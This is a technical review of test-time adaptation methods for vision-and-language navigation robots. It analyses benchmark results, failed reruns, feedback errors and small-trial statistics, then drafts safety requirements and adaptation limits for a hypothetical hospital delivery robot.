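Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Batch Size Can Be One* to have largely solved the single-sample problem for image classification. Their method, OriTTA, computes an ideal point for each class from the released classifier before any test data arrive. It then updates the network only when an image's internal features already lie near the ideal point for the predicted class, and the update moves the features closer to that point. The ideal points stay fixed, so the model can't shift its own targets as it drifts, unlike the classifier with two bell curves. OriTTA also keeps one image per predicted class in memory and restores the released model if its predictions for those images bunch together.

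Hwang and colleagues tested OriTTA with a batch size of one in 16 settings, and it had the highest mean accuracy in all of them. The settings covered four networks and two orders of images, with and without a restart for each new kind of image corruption. On foggy photographs, recent rival methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs, while OriTTA never collapsed. In one of the settings with a restart, TENT got 1.5% of the foggy images right, while OriTTA got 59% right.

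Zero collapses in 100 runs is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to about 3%, and the automatic reset contributed to that result. The bigger obstacle to using OriTTA for navigation is that it requires a fixed list of classes. DUET scores whichever places the robot can reach at that moment, so there is no obvious set of ideal points to compute in advance.

### Forgetting, and learning from the wrong building

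An adapting robot can lose earlier skills without collapsing. If every update changes the same parameters, what the robot learns in a hospital can overwrite what it learned in a school. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Negative transfer occurs when the hospital updates remain in place and make the robot perform worse in the school. Hu and colleagues store separate prompts for different scenes to avoid both problems.

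To test FSTTA for forgetting, Gao and colleagues let DUET adapt on REVERIE's unseen validation split, then switched adaptation off and tested it in the training buildings. It succeeded in 71.78% of episodes, about the same as the released policy, whose success rate the paper lists as both 71.15% and 71.75%. With adaptation on in the training buildings, the policy that had already adapted to the unseen split succeeded in 74.12% of episodes, and one that started fresh succeeded in 75.48%. These results show no sign of forgetting and perhaps a small negative transfer. However, they are weak evidence about methods that change the policy more, and if FSTTA changed DUET as little here as it did in Wang and colleagues' rerun, it had little chance to cause forgetting.

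The same paper has stronger evidence against plain entropy minimisation. When Gao and colleagues combined the seen and unseen validation splits into one stream, TENT lowered DUET's success rate by 2.6 points, from 57.49% to 54.86%. When they ran the splits separately, TENT lowered it by only 1.0 point on the seen split and 0.1 on the unseen one. If mixing the buildings made no difference, the combined loss should lie between those two values. Switching between familiar and unfamiliar buildings is a plausible cause of the larger loss, but the combined stream was also longer. It is also unclear what the stream contained, because averaging DUET's separate results, weighted by the number of episodes in each split, gives about 54% for the frozen policy, not 57.49%.

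HAMT, an older transformer-based navigator, shows the largest drop. Hu and colleagues report that TENT left its success rate on REVERIE's seen split almost unchanged but lowered it from 32.95% to 30.56% on the unseen validation split and from 30.40% to 23.73% on the test split. They see such losses as a sign of negative transfer, but bad updates within a single building could produce the same numbers. To separate the two causes, a tester would have to adapt the robot in one building, freeze it, and measure it in another.

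In the same table, TENT does not harm DUET, but this may not show that the newer navigator is more robust. The table's TENT results for DUET are identical to those Gao and colleagues had published for the version that resets before every episode, so the HAMT and DUET rows may come from different procedures.

Storing prompts separately helps only if the robot picks suitable ones. When Hu and colleagues had their method reuse only the stored prompt whose scene looked most similar, DUET reached 50.47% on unseen validation. Mixing several prompts raised this to 56.92%. A new room often resembles parts of several earlier ones, so the closest prompt can carry over behavior that doesn't suit the new room. According to their appendix, Hu and colleagues keep each mix within the range of the stored prompts by setting negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest.

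### The order of the tasks

The order of an agent's tasks affects its policy more with some adaptation methods than with others. Hwang and colleagues compared shuffled images with images sorted into long runs of one class. EATA, a method that skips some samples, averaged 38.22% accuracy on the shuffled images and 30.78% on the sorted ones. Accuracy hardly changed for TENT and most of the other methods.

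The likely reason is that EATA skips samples whose predictions closely resemble the running average of earlier predictions, as well as samples with uncertain predictions. In a long run of one class, almost every prediction resembles that average, so EATA learns very little from the run. A robot that delivers to the kitchen all morning and to the offices all afternoon would produce runs like this.

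Navigation papers tend to average results over several episode orders, which hides how much the order matters. Gao and colleagues reported the mean of five shuffles, and Wang and colleagues reported the mean of three. A real robot gets only one order, and its result may be well below the mean. Shuffling a whole split also moves the simulated robot from building to building, while a real one may spend months in the same place.

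### A gain that later reverses

An adapting agent that does well on one pass through a benchmark may still get worse later. Wang and colleagues ran ATENA and FETA through the unseen split of REVERIE three times in a row without restoring the original policy, and measured success after each round, averaged over three random seeds. ATENA improved in the first round but then declined, ending below the unadapted agent. FETA improved in all three rounds.

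A robot that makes 30 deliveries a day would take almost four months to complete the 3,522 episodes of the first round, so a trial of that length could end while ATENA still looked like an improvement.

Wang and colleagues suggest that ATENA declined because it applies one verdict to every move in an episode. Its self-prediction head may also have contributed, since later rounds would build on any episodes the head labelled wrongly. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. It also repeats the same instructions in every round, so FETA's steady rise may partly come from practising the same tasks. A robot that keeps getting new tasks might gain less.

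### When the feedback is wrong

Human feedback is supposed to prevent the drift that entropy alone allows, but people make mistakes. Wang and colleagues simulated these mistakes by randomly flipping the yes and no answers used by FETA. Success fell as fewer answers were correct, but the agent still did better than without adaptation when only 60% were correct. Of the accuracy levels they tried, the agent did worse than the unadapted one only at 50%, where an answer carries no information.

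In Wang and colleagues' comparison with human judgment, three people agreed with the simulator's formula on 71 of 90 moves (78.9%). They rejected 8 of the 44 moves that the formula counted as helpful and approved 11 of the 46 that it didn't. With so few moves, the true agreement rate could be from about 69% to 86%. Only one person judged each move, so we can't tell from this study how often people would agree with one another.

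It is tempting to conclude that 79% is safely above 60%. But random flips spread the errors evenly, while FETA gives more weight to answers that contradict the policy. For a correct move with a probability of 0.9, a mistaken no has a weight of 0.94 and a correct yes only 0.25. The two cancel out when people answer correctly 79% of the time:

$$0.79 \times 0.25 \approx 0.21 \times 0.94$$

In the human study, people approved 82% of the moves that the formula classed as helpful, which is barely above that level. FETA's weighting is good at correcting confident mistakes, but it also makes a person's mistaken rejection especially harmful when the robot was confidently right. This problem disappears for moves with probabilities nearer 0.5.

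Even accurate feedback can make a navigator worse if it leaves something out. FeedTTA rewards every success equally, however long the route, so it can reinforce wandering that happens to end at the goal. When Wang and colleagues ran it with DUET on unseen REVERIE buildings, success rose from 46.98% to 53.85%, but success weighted by path length (SPL) fell from 33.73% to 28.66%. The other two navigators they tried showed the same pattern.

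Deliberate manipulation is harder to average out than honest mistakes. A misleading poster can confuse a frozen policy while the poster is in view. An adapting policy also learns from the image, so the poster can affect its decisions in other rooms. Someone who gives feedback could answer honestly except about one fire door. Their overall accuracy might be 95%, even though every answer about that door is wrong. Testing the robot with randomly flipped labels does not cover this case.

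### Skipping, anchoring and resetting

Developers have three main replies to these failures, and each gives up some of the benefit of adaptation.

An agent can refuse to learn from unreliable samples. EATA and SAR, the method of Niu and colleagues, both ignore samples with high entropy, because these often produce large and misleading gradients. SAR also looks for parameters at which small disturbances do little damage. For an input $x$ it minimises the worst entropy within a small radius $\rho$ of the current parameters:

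$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} H(x;\, \theta + \epsilon)$$

On the mixed REVERIE stream, the frozen policy scored 57.49%, TENT 54.86%, EATA 57.31% and SAR 57.80%, so skipping prevented nearly all the harm but brought almost no gain. It helped much less with HAMT on the test split, where SAR scored 25.86% and recovered about two of the nearly seven points that TENT had lost.

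Filters of this kind let confident mistakes through. The wrong turn that Ko and colleagues recorded at 98.1% confidence has an entropy of only about 0.1, so an entropy threshold would treat it as a good example to learn from. Seto and colleagues add that skipping high-entropy samples leaves few updates at the start, when the robot needs them most, and that some kinds of sample may never contribute. Their method gradually reduces the influence of these samples instead of skipping them, and they report better accuracy on image classification, including early in the stream.

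Anchoring holds the model near its released version. The simplest form adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the current and original parameters. Hoang and colleagues' method, PeTTA, adjusts the strength of the anchor during use. For each class $y$ it compares the running average of the network's internal features, $\hat\mu_t^y$, with their average on training data, $\mu_0^y$:

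$$\gamma_t^y = 1 - \exp\left(-(\hat\mu_t^y - \mu_0^y)^\top (\Sigma_0^y)^{-1} (\hat\mu_t^y - \mu_0^y)\right)$$

$\Sigma_0^y$ records how much each feature normally varies. If a single feature has drifted by 0.3 standard deviations, $\gamma$ is 0.09, and at one standard deviation it is 0.63. As $\gamma$ rises, PeTTA strengthens the pull towards the original model and slows its updates. PeTTA stayed stable over the 20 passes in which RoTTA got steadily worse. Like OriTTA, it needs a fixed list of classes. The anchor in R²A suits a navigator better because it compares action probabilities with those of the released policy and needs no such list. With either method, a strong anchor keeps the robot close to a policy that may work poorly in its current building.

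A reset removes all accumulated errors, along with everything useful the agent has learned. In the experiment with TENT, resetting before every episode avoided the two-point loss on the test split but left the agent only 0.1 points above the frozen policy. Resetting less often keeps more of the learning, but then someone has to decide when to reset. SAR resets when its average entropy becomes unusually low, as it does after a collapse. That rule would miss a more limited decline, such as a robot forgetting how to find the stairs, and detecting such a decline without labels is a separate problem.

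## Why does a better benchmark score not show that the robot will behave correctly?

When an adapting navigator scores higher in unseen buildings than its frozen version, it is tempting to conclude that it will behave correctly in the building where it is about to work. For that to follow, five things have to be true:

- Another team running the same method would also find the gain.
- The gain also occurs in buildings that the developers didn't use to choose their settings.
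- The score measures the behaviour the user needs.
- The average gain applies to this building and to the tasks people will give the robot there.
- A physical robot gains about as much as a simulated one.

Published results on adapting navigators leave room for doubt about all five.

### A gain that disappeared in a rerun

Gao and colleagues reported that FSTTA, their fast-slow method, raised DUET's success rate on REVERIE's unseen validation split from 46.98% to 54.15%, or about 250 more successes in 3,522 episodes. When Wang and colleagues ran the released code in 2026, they got 46.86%, or about four fewer successes than the frozen DUET policy.

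| DUET with FSTTA | Frozen | Original result | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVERIE seen, success (%) | 71.75 | 75.48 | 71.68 |
| REVERIE unseen, success (%) | 46.98 | 54.15 | 46.86 |
| REVERIE unseen, SPL (%) | 33.73 | 36.41 | 33.71 |
| R2R unseen, success (%) | 72 | 75 | 68 |
| R2R unseen, SPL (%) | 60 | 62 | 57 |

The released code lowered success on R2R by four points, whereas the original paper reported a gain of three. Testing on REVERIE alone would have suggested that the code had no effect.

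The original gain has fewer independent confirmations than it appears to. Ko and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both list 54.15% for FSTTA with DUET, but they probably copied the original result. Their rows match it to the second decimal place in all twelve numbers (four scores on each of three splits), and a new run with shuffled episodes would almost certainly have differed somewhere. Copying results is common and saves computing time, but here it would mean that the three papers report a single measurement. Wang and colleagues also report 54.15% for FSTTA, but with ScaleVLN, a different navigator that scored 54.25% without adaptation.

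The results that Ko and colleagues obtained themselves look more like the rerun. FSTTA lowered HAMT's success rate by 0.06 points and that of GOAT, a newer navigator, by 0.03. In another experiment, they gave TENT and FSTTA human feedback on whether uncertain episodes had succeeded. TENT raised DUET's success rate to 55.69%, but FSTTA left it at 46.95%. They suggest that the way FSTTA alters gradient directions conflicts with the feedback. Their version of FSTTA may also have hardly changed DUET with or without feedback. If the paper's figure for FSTTA without feedback comes from someone else's run, it can't be used to check this.

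The gap could have several innocent explanations. The released code may contain a fault that the code used for the paper didn't have, and Ko and colleagues mention a reported problem. The two teams also used different hardware and averaged over different numbers of shuffles, five in the original and three in the rerun. Shuffling alone seems unlikely to have moved an average by seven points, though neither team reports how much its runs varied.

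The published equations suggest another possibility. In the original ablation, the fast updates brought DUET to 49.82%, and adding the slow update brought it to 54.15%, so more than half of the gain depended on the slow update. That update takes one step from the previous slow result, $\theta_{\text{old}}$. If $h$ is the weighted average displacement of the saved parameters from $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the formulas give a step of length

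$$\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} \rVert = \gamma \lVert h \rVert$$

With the published learning rate, $\gamma = 0.001$, the agent keeps a thousandth of the distance it has moved. Taken literally, the rule resets the agent almost completely every four episodes. This would help explain why the rerun found so little change on REVERIE, but it would not explain where the original gain came from. An optimiser that rescales each step could make the slow update hundreds of times larger, so a small difference between two versions of the code could have a large effect.

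The running times also differ. FSTTA took 1.3 times as long per instruction as plain DUET in the original paper, 2.9 times as long in the rerun, and 6.8 times as long in Hu and colleagues' measurements. Each team used a different graphics card, which may explain some of the difference, but the three programs may also have run slightly different computations.

An assessor therefore can't assume that a robot will gain seven points just because it runs FSTTA. The developer has to measure the gain again with the code that will go on the robot. None of this shows that Gao and colleagues misreported what they measured.

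Rerunning a method can also confirm part of its reported gain. Ko and colleagues reported 68.11% for ATENA on the same split, and Wang and colleagues got 61.95% when they ran its released code. The improvement over the frozen policy shrank from 21 points to 15, which is still substantial.

How FETA compares with ATENA depends on whether one uses ATENA's rerun or published results. Wang and colleagues report that FETA's SPL is 18.3% higher in relative terms than ATENA's in their rerun. Against the SPL that Ko and colleagues published, the lead would be about 10%. On the seen split, FETA's success rate of 82.29% is higher than ATENA's in the rerun (81.40%) but lower than its published rate (84.33%). Wang and colleagues ran every method under the same conditions, which is the fairer procedure, but developers normally know their own method better than their rivals' and may find better settings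 for it.

### The gain varies from one set of buildings to another

On REVERIE's test split, which uses other unseen buildings, FSTTA's published gain with DUET was only 0.89 points. The gains from ATENA and IDEA with DUET show a similar drop. The next table gives the gains in success rate that each method's developers reported.

| Method and starting policy | Gain on unseen validation (points) | Gain on test (points) |
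|---|---|---|
| FSTTA with DUET | 7.17 | 0.89 |
| IDEA with DUET | 9.94 | 2.61 |
| ATENA with DUET | 21.13 | 1.77 |
| ATENA with GOAT | 13.84 | 4.31 |
| FSTTA with HM3D | 1.13 | 3.31 |
| IDEA with HAMT | 1.97 | 2.41 |
| ATENA with HAMT | 1.05 | 2.15 |

One likely cause is tuning. Hu and colleagues compared several prompt lengths and library sizes on the unseen validation split, chose the values at which performance levelled off, and reported their main validation result on the same split. This is normal in machine learning, but it means the validation score partly reflects how well the settings fit the buildings in that split.

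Tuning doesn't explain the last three rows, where the gain is larger on the test split than on validation. (HM3D is a navigator trained on a larger collection of buildings.) Before adaptation, DUET also scores 5.5 points higher on the test split than on validation, so adaptation may have fewer errors to correct there. A developer who had seen only ATENA's validation result with DUET would have expected about twelve times the gain that occurred on the test split.

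Wang and colleagues report only validation results for REVERIE, so FETA has no comparable check on that benchmark. FETA's threshold for requesting feedback also differs by split, at the 70th percentile in seen buildings and the 30th in unseen ones. They explain that these values balance the burden of feedback against navigation performance.

In defence of this choice, a developer usually knows whether a customer's building was in the training data. But the two categories are harder to separate in practice than in a benchmark. A robot may have been trained on one of a hotel chain's fifty floors, all built to the same plan, and a renovated office may be partly familiar and partly new. The developer would have to choose a percentile for such places without knowing which value works best.

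The score also depends on the help the agent received, which in FETA's case came from a simulator that had the true location of the goal. A robot whose users stop answering after the first week will not have the same information, so its expected gain differs from the one in the table.

### More successes, but longer routes

Kim and colleagues say that FeedTTA outperforms state-of-the-art methods that train offline on REVERIE. But when Wang and colleagues reran FeedTTA, it raised DUET's success rate on unseen validation but lowered its SPL, so whether it improved DUET depends on which score one uses.

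Dividing one score by the other shows how direct the successful routes were. Failed episodes contribute nothing to SPL, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{SPL}}{\mathrm{SR}} = \text{the average of } \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right) \text{ over successful episodes}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the shortest distance to the goal and $p_i$ the distance travelled. For the frozen policy this is $33.73/46.98 \approx 0.72$, and with FeedTTA it is $28.66/53.85 \approx 0.53$. If every success had exactly the average efficiency, the robot would have gone from travelling about 14 m to reach a goal 10 m away to travelling about 19 m.

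The lower SPL must come from tasks that the frozen policy had already completed, where the adapting agent either took longer routes or failed. New successes can't lower SPL, because each one adds to the total however long its route. So we know from two averages alone that adaptation made some tasks go worse.

The rise in the oracle success rate from 51.07% to 62.60% suggests the same kind of wandering. The share of episodes in which the agent passed close enough to the goal but finished somewhere else grew from about 4% to almost 9%. A developer might accept this in a robot that delivers post at night, but probably not in one that guides visitors through a clinic.

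SPL isn't enough to settle every such question either. On the test split of R2R-CE, FSTTA raised the success rate of BEVBert, a navigator that builds a top-down map, from 59% to 60% and left its SPL at 50%, but its mean navigation error grew from 4.70 m to 5.45 m. If successful episodes ended 1 m from the goal on average in both cases, the failed ones ended an average of about 12 m away with FSTTA, compared with about 10 m without it.

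A robot can also reach the right place by the wrong route. Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) measures how closely the robot's path follows the one described in the instruction. Wang and colleagues ran ATENA with GR-DUET, the agent that keeps a growing map, in GSA-R2R's non-residential buildings. Success rose from 47% to 48%, but nDTW fell from 54% to 50%. A robot told to go around the waiting area could go straight through it, and the episode would still count as a success if the robot stopped close enough to the goal.

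None of these scores counts collisions, and adding a collision score to R2R or REVERIE would not help, because the agent jumps between fixed viewpoints. The simulator would first need furniture that the robot can hit and people who move.

### What the average leaves out

The change in the success rate is the difference between two numbers that benchmark tables rarely give separately:

$$\text{change in success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks fixed} - \text{tasks broken}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

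A task is "fixed" if only the adapted policy completes it and "broken" if only the frozen policy does. FSTTA's original gain of about 250 successes could mean 250 tasks fixed and none broken, or 600 fixed and 350 broken. Both give the same score, but the second would be a serious problem for an assessor, because a certificate based on tests of the frozen policy would be wrong about every broken task those tests included. Similarly, a change of zero can mean that the policy stayed the same or that adaptation fixed as many tasks as it broke.

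The examples that accompany these results don't help much. Gao and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all illustrate their methods with episodes in which frozen DUET fails and the adapted agent succeeds. They chose these episodes to explain what the methods do well. A reader who wants to know what the methods break would need episodes in which frozen DUET succeeds and the adapted agent fails.

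The effect of adaptation can vary by building as well as by task. R2R's unseen validation split covers only 11 buildings. Thousands of episodes can give a precise average for those buildings, but 11 buildings are a small sample of the places where a robot might work. If each building counted equally, a mean gain of about seven points could come from 12-point gains in eight buildings and six-point losses in the other three. A customer whose building resembled one of those three would do better with adaptation switched off.

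Publishing the success rate for each building and the list of broken tasks would take almost no extra work, since the developers already have the records. Readers could also see whether the broken tasks have something in common, such as stairs or glass doors, which would make them more urgent than the same number of failures scattered at random.

### From the simulator to a real corridor

A navigator can lose much of its performance before it is put on a robot, just from a change in the kind of instruction. Wang and colleagues tested DUET, trained on REVERIE's short commands, on the step-by-step instructions of R2R, which uses buildings from the same collection. It succeeded in 29.84% of unseen episodes, compared with 72% for DUET trained on R2R. Adaptation recovered only a small part of that difference. FETA raised the success rate to 36.91%, while ATENA raised it to 31.25% but lowered SPL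 from 9.03% to 8.41%.

Camera and motor faults can also make a robot navigate badly. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), an early study of this problem, gave frozen navigation agents simulated faults such as a cracked lens, poor lighting, a drift to one side while driving, or a motor that could no longer turn the robot in one direction. The agents had to reach a point or an object and did not have to follow written instructions. Some standard agents did much worse under the faults or failed altogether. Letting agents adapt to the visual faults without labels helped, but they still did much worse than the undamaged robot.

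*Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) introduced VLN-PE, a physics-based simulator for testing how well humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots follow navigation instructions. The robots can bump into things and fall over. Existing navigators performed considerably worse there than in the usual simulators, partly because of a narrower view, changes in lighting, collisions and falls. A fall ends an episode whatever the policy had planned to do next, and if a policy has only ever moved between photographs, its developers have had no chance to see it fall.

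These two studies show that a ranking on clean images can omit the conditions that cause a robot to fail. They are mainly evidence about frozen agents, and they don't show that adaptation makes physical faults worse. An agent that adapted well to a cracked lens would be very useful.

Wang and colleagues tested FETA on a physical robot, with BEVBert as the starting policy and 20 episodes at each of two sites. Success rose from 40% to 55% in an office (from 8 episodes to 11) and from 30% to 40% in a laboratory (from 6 to 8).

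With so few episodes, the true success rates could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a success rate $\hat p$ measured over $n$ episodes:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. With $n = 20$, the results are:

| Site and policy | Successes | Measured rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
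|---|---|---|---|
| Office, frozen | 8 of 20 | 40 | 22 to 61 |
| Office, FETA | 11 of 20 | 55 | 34 to 74 |
| Laboratory, frozen | 6 of 20 | 30 | 15 to 52 |
| Laboratory, FETA | 8 of 20 | 40 | 22 to 61 |

The two office intervals overlap from 34% to 61%. Overlap doesn't prove that the two rates are equal, so it is better to look at the difference directly. Newcombe's method, a standard way to combine the two intervals, gives a range for the change from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 41. If adaptation had no effect, about half of such trials would still show a difference of at least three successes in either direction. Pooling the two sites gives 14 successes against 19, each out of 40 episodes, and the range for the change is still about −9 to +32 points.

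These calculations treat the episodes as independent. If both policies attempted the same 20 tasks, comparing them task by task could be more sensitive, but it would still not establish an improvement in the office. Even in the best case, where three failures became successes and no successes became failures, all three changes would go the same way by chance one time in four.

Twenty episodes also leave little time for adaptation. FETA makes at most one small update after each episode, so the first episode ran on the released policy and the last on a policy that had been updated at most 19 times. In simulation, FETA raised BEVBert's success on unseen R2R-CE episodes from 58% to 61%. The gain over these 20 episodes was five times as large, and after so few updates, some of it may be due to luck.

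The trial also did not test how FETA chooses when to ask for help, because FETA starts choosing only after 150 episodes. Unless the developers loaded values from an earlier run, a person had to answer every time.

Wang and colleagues reasonably call their robot results "initial evidence". The trial shows that the method can run on a real machine and caused no obvious collapse in two rooms. The results are compatible with either a large improvement or a moderate decline, and the trial provides little evidence about rare events. A fault that occurs once in 100 episodes would be absent from a 20-episode trial about 82% of the time.

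### What a better score is good for

Benchmarks remain the best available way to compare methods because every agent gets the same buildings, instructions and starting points, conditions that a real office cannot repeat exactly. They also let developers change one component at a time. When Wang and colleagues replaced FETA's choice of which move to ask about with a random choice, keeping the number of questions equal, success on unseen REVERIE episodes fell from 68.33% to 57.66%. This is good evidence that the choice of move matters in that setting, and a trial with 20 deliveries could not have isolated the effect.

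Some methods also improve more than one starting policy. Wang and colleagues tested FETA with three navigators on unseen REVERIE episodes, and it improved all of them, by 21 points for DUET, 15 for GOAT and 16 for ScaleVLN. IDEA helped HAMT and DUET on REVERIE, and DUET and BEVBert on R2R. Hu and colleagues found that all five rival methods lowered HAMT's SPL on the REVERIE test split, while IDEA raised it by almost two points. A method that works with several networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

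REVERIE, R2R and R2R-CE share their buildings, so a gain on all three is weaker evidence about new places than it seems. FETA gained between one and three points on GSA-R2R, which has different and more varied buildings, and between zero and two on ordinary R2R. Ko and colleagues suggest that navigators trained with step-by-step guidance have less to learn from a verdict on a whole episode, which may partly explain why their own method gains less there too. In a customer's new building, the direction of FETA's effect is easier to predict than its size, and an improvement of two points seems a safer guess than one of twenty.

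A low score is more informative than a high one. If a policy often stops in the wrong room when the simulator gives it perfect movement and sharp images, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a robot whose wheels slip. Developers can reject that policy in simulation and run physical trials only on those that remain. Policies that score well still need these trials to check how close the robot passes to people and whether it can still find the stairs after a month of updates.

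## What must be written down before testing, and what do laws and standards ask?

A test can show that a robot meets a requirement only if somebody has written that requirement down. For an adapting robot, the developer needs to write down the operating domain, the hazards, numerical requirements, and a specification of the adaptation itself.

Suppose a robot carries medicines, linen and laboratory samples around a hospital. Staff tell it in ordinary words where to go, and it adjusts its policy as it learns the building. The numbers given for this robot are illustrations, and a real developer would have to derive them from a risk assessment.

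### The operating domain

The hospital robot's operating domain might cover floors 0 to 3 of one named building, in dry corridors at least 1.8 m wide, at speeds up to 1 m/s. The people it meets include visitors, children and patients with walking frames. It takes instructions only from trained staff and doesn't operate during a fire alarm. For each condition, the document should also explain how the robot detects that the condition no longer holds and what it then does. On a wet floor, for example, it could stop and call a porter.

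Roy and colleagues point out that many robots have succeeded because their developers could restrict the environment and the tasks. They would call a system truly autonomous only if it could run long enough for almost every prior assumption to fail. If a robot stays in a hospital for years, some of those assumptions will fail as storerooms become wards and new kinds of bed arrive.

A written domain is easier to test if the developer divides it into a finite list of situations. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated ship in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*. They describe the traffic by the density of two types of vessel (none, low or high for each) and the time to a collision (short or long), which gives up to 18 situations. For the hospital, three levels of crowding, two of lighting, and doors that are open or closed would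 give 12.

An adapting robot's list of test situations, unlike a frozen robot's, needs to include the policy's age. A crowded corridor on the first day and the same corridor after a month of updates are different situations, because the policy may have changed in between. With three policy ages (new, one week and one month), the 12 situations become 36.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, similarly requires the manufacturer to begin by determining the limits of a machine, including its intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For an adapting robot, such misuse could include a busy nurse answering "no" to every question in the hope that the robot will stop asking.

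### Hazards that learning can create

The Machinery Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of an injury. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from the intended evolution of a machine's "self-evolving behaviour", so a list of only what the released policy might do wrong is incomplete.

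| Hazard | How an update could contribute |
|---|---|
| The robot hits a patient at a corner | It learns a shorter route through a busier corridor |
| It enters an isolation room | Rewards for successful deliveries strengthen a shortcut through the room |
| It blocks a fire door | Wrong answers from staff teach it to stop too early |
| It keeps moving past its destination | The policy collapses and no longer selects the stop action |
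| It takes a medicine to the wrong ward | Updates made in one ward change its decisions in another |

The Regulation also requires the manufacturer to first eliminate or minimise hazards through the design, then add protective measures against those that remain, and finally inform users about any residual risk.

This order suits adapting robots because some design choices work for every version of the policy. If the isolation rooms have electronic locks and the robot has no pass for them, no update can teach it to open those doors. It could still follow somebody through an open door, so the hospital also needs a protective measure.

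### Three requirements for the hospital robot

Some requirements must hold for every version of the policy, while others describe performance that may vary. One way to separate them is to ask whether a later success could make up for a failure. The delivery time for clean sheets may vary, because an early delivery the next day roughly makes up for one that is ten minutes late. The requirement not to knock over a patient must hold for every version, because no later success makes up for that failure.

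The hospital robot has these three requirements:

- **Speed near people.** If a person has been within 1.5 m for a full second, the robot moves at no more than 0.3 m/s.
- **Forbidden rooms.** The robot never enters an isolation room or an operating theatre, even if someone tells it to.
- **Success.** The adapted policy's success rate is at most 3 percentage points below that of the frozen policy on the same tasks.

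Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. In it, the speed requirement becomes

$$\varphi_{\text{speed}} = \mathbf{G}\bigl(\mathbf{H}_{[0,1]}(d < 1.5) \rightarrow v \le 0.3\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest person and $v$ is the robot's speed in metres per second. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment of the run", $\mathbf{H}_{[0,1]}$ means "throughout the past second", and the arrow means "if, then".

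The rule allows a one-second grace period because a robot can't change speed instantly. If it is moving at 1 m/s, takes 0.3 s to react and then brakes at 1 m/s², it needs another 0.7 s to slow to 0.3 m/s, for a total of 1 s. Without the grace period, the robot would break the rule whenever someone stepped out of a doorway, even if it responded correctly.

Writing the rule this precisely also reveals collisions it doesn't prevent. Suppose a person comes out of a doorway 1.2 m ahead and walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. They collide after about half a second, while the robot is still moving at about 0.8 m/s. The robot hasn't broken the rule, because the person has been close for less than a second. If the robot had approached the doorway at 0.3 m/s and braked on detecting the person, it would have stopped just before they met. The hospital therefore needs a separate speed limit near doors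 and blind corners.

The distance $d$ must be the true distance, which the test team measures with its own equipment. If $d$ came from the robot's person detector, the robot would pass every time the detector missed someone.

The rule about forbidden rooms is simpler. If $x$ is the robot's position and $F$ is the forbidden area,

$$\varphi_{\text{rooms}} = \mathbf{G}\,\neg(x \in F)$$

The area $F$ should extend slightly beyond the doors to allow for errors in the robot's position estimate. Both rules must hold for $\pi_{\theta_k}$ at every $k$, in every stream within the operating domain.

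The success requirement is a statement about an average, so no single delivery can show whether the robot meets it:

$$\mathrm{SR}(\pi_{\theta_k}) \ge \mathrm{SR}(\pi_{\theta_0}) - 0.03$$

If the frozen policy completes 82% of a fixed set of deliveries, the adapted policy must complete at least 79%. The test design determines how many deliveries are needed to show this. Each adapted policy must be compared with the released policy $\theta_0$, because small losses can add up. If each version were compared only with the one before, ten updates could each lose two points, stay within the three-point margin and leave the robot 20 points worse.

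An average can also hide new delivery failures concentrated in one ward, such as intensive care, so the developer should apply the margin to each ward separately. This requirement shouldn't cover urgent blood deliveries, because a failure could injure a patient. The developer could exclude them from the operating domain or write a stricter requirement for them.

### Requirements with probabilities

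No developer can guarantee that a sensor will never miss a person, so some requirements must be stated as probabilities. For a ship, Vázquez and colleagues set upper limits on the probability of failure, written in a temporal logic that a computer can check against a model of the ship. Before release, they estimate how likely the ship is to pass from each situation to any other, or to a failure. During use, they update these probabilities and check the limits again. If the model breaks a limit, the method blocks the most dangerous situations one at a time, up to four, until the model meets the limits or the method ends without success.

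The method restored compliance in 14 of 20 simulated variants in which random disturbances had caused violations, while the fixed controller failed in all 20. Blocking a situation in the model represents a real manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, so the result depends on the ship being able to stop in time.

The limits themselves were very loose. One of them allowed a near-collision within the next 50 situations with a probability of up to 0.95. If the chance is the same in each situation, a ship with a near-collision in about one situation in 17 would still meet that limit:

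$$1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

The authors call their evaluation preliminary, and these numbers are enough to show how the method works. But a hospital robot could pass 50 people in a morning, so even a robot formally guaranteed to meet a similar limit could have a near-collision almost every morning.

### Specifying the adaptation

The specification of the adaptation describes which changes the developer asks an assessor to accept in advance. For the hospital robot, it could look like this:

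| Question | Entry for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| What may change? | The scales and shifts in the last four normalisation layers, about 6,000 numbers |
| What must stay fixed? | The person detector, the speed controller and the map of forbidden rooms |
| How far may it change? | No number moves more than 0.05 from its released value, and the policy chooses a different move from the frozen one in at most 10% of 500 stored decisions |
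| How often? | At most once a night, while the robot is charging |
| From whose feedback? | Twelve trained porters, with at most 10% wrong answers; if nobody answers, the robot doesn't update |
| When does it reset? | After 30 updates, after building work, or after any breach of a safety requirement |
| What does a reset restore? | All parameters, stored feedback and thresholds |

Software can easily enforce the limit on parameter changes, but the limit only loosely limits changes in behaviour, since a tiny parameter change can reverse a close decision. Comparing decisions with those of the frozen policy catches some of these reversals, but only among the 500 decisions in the set.

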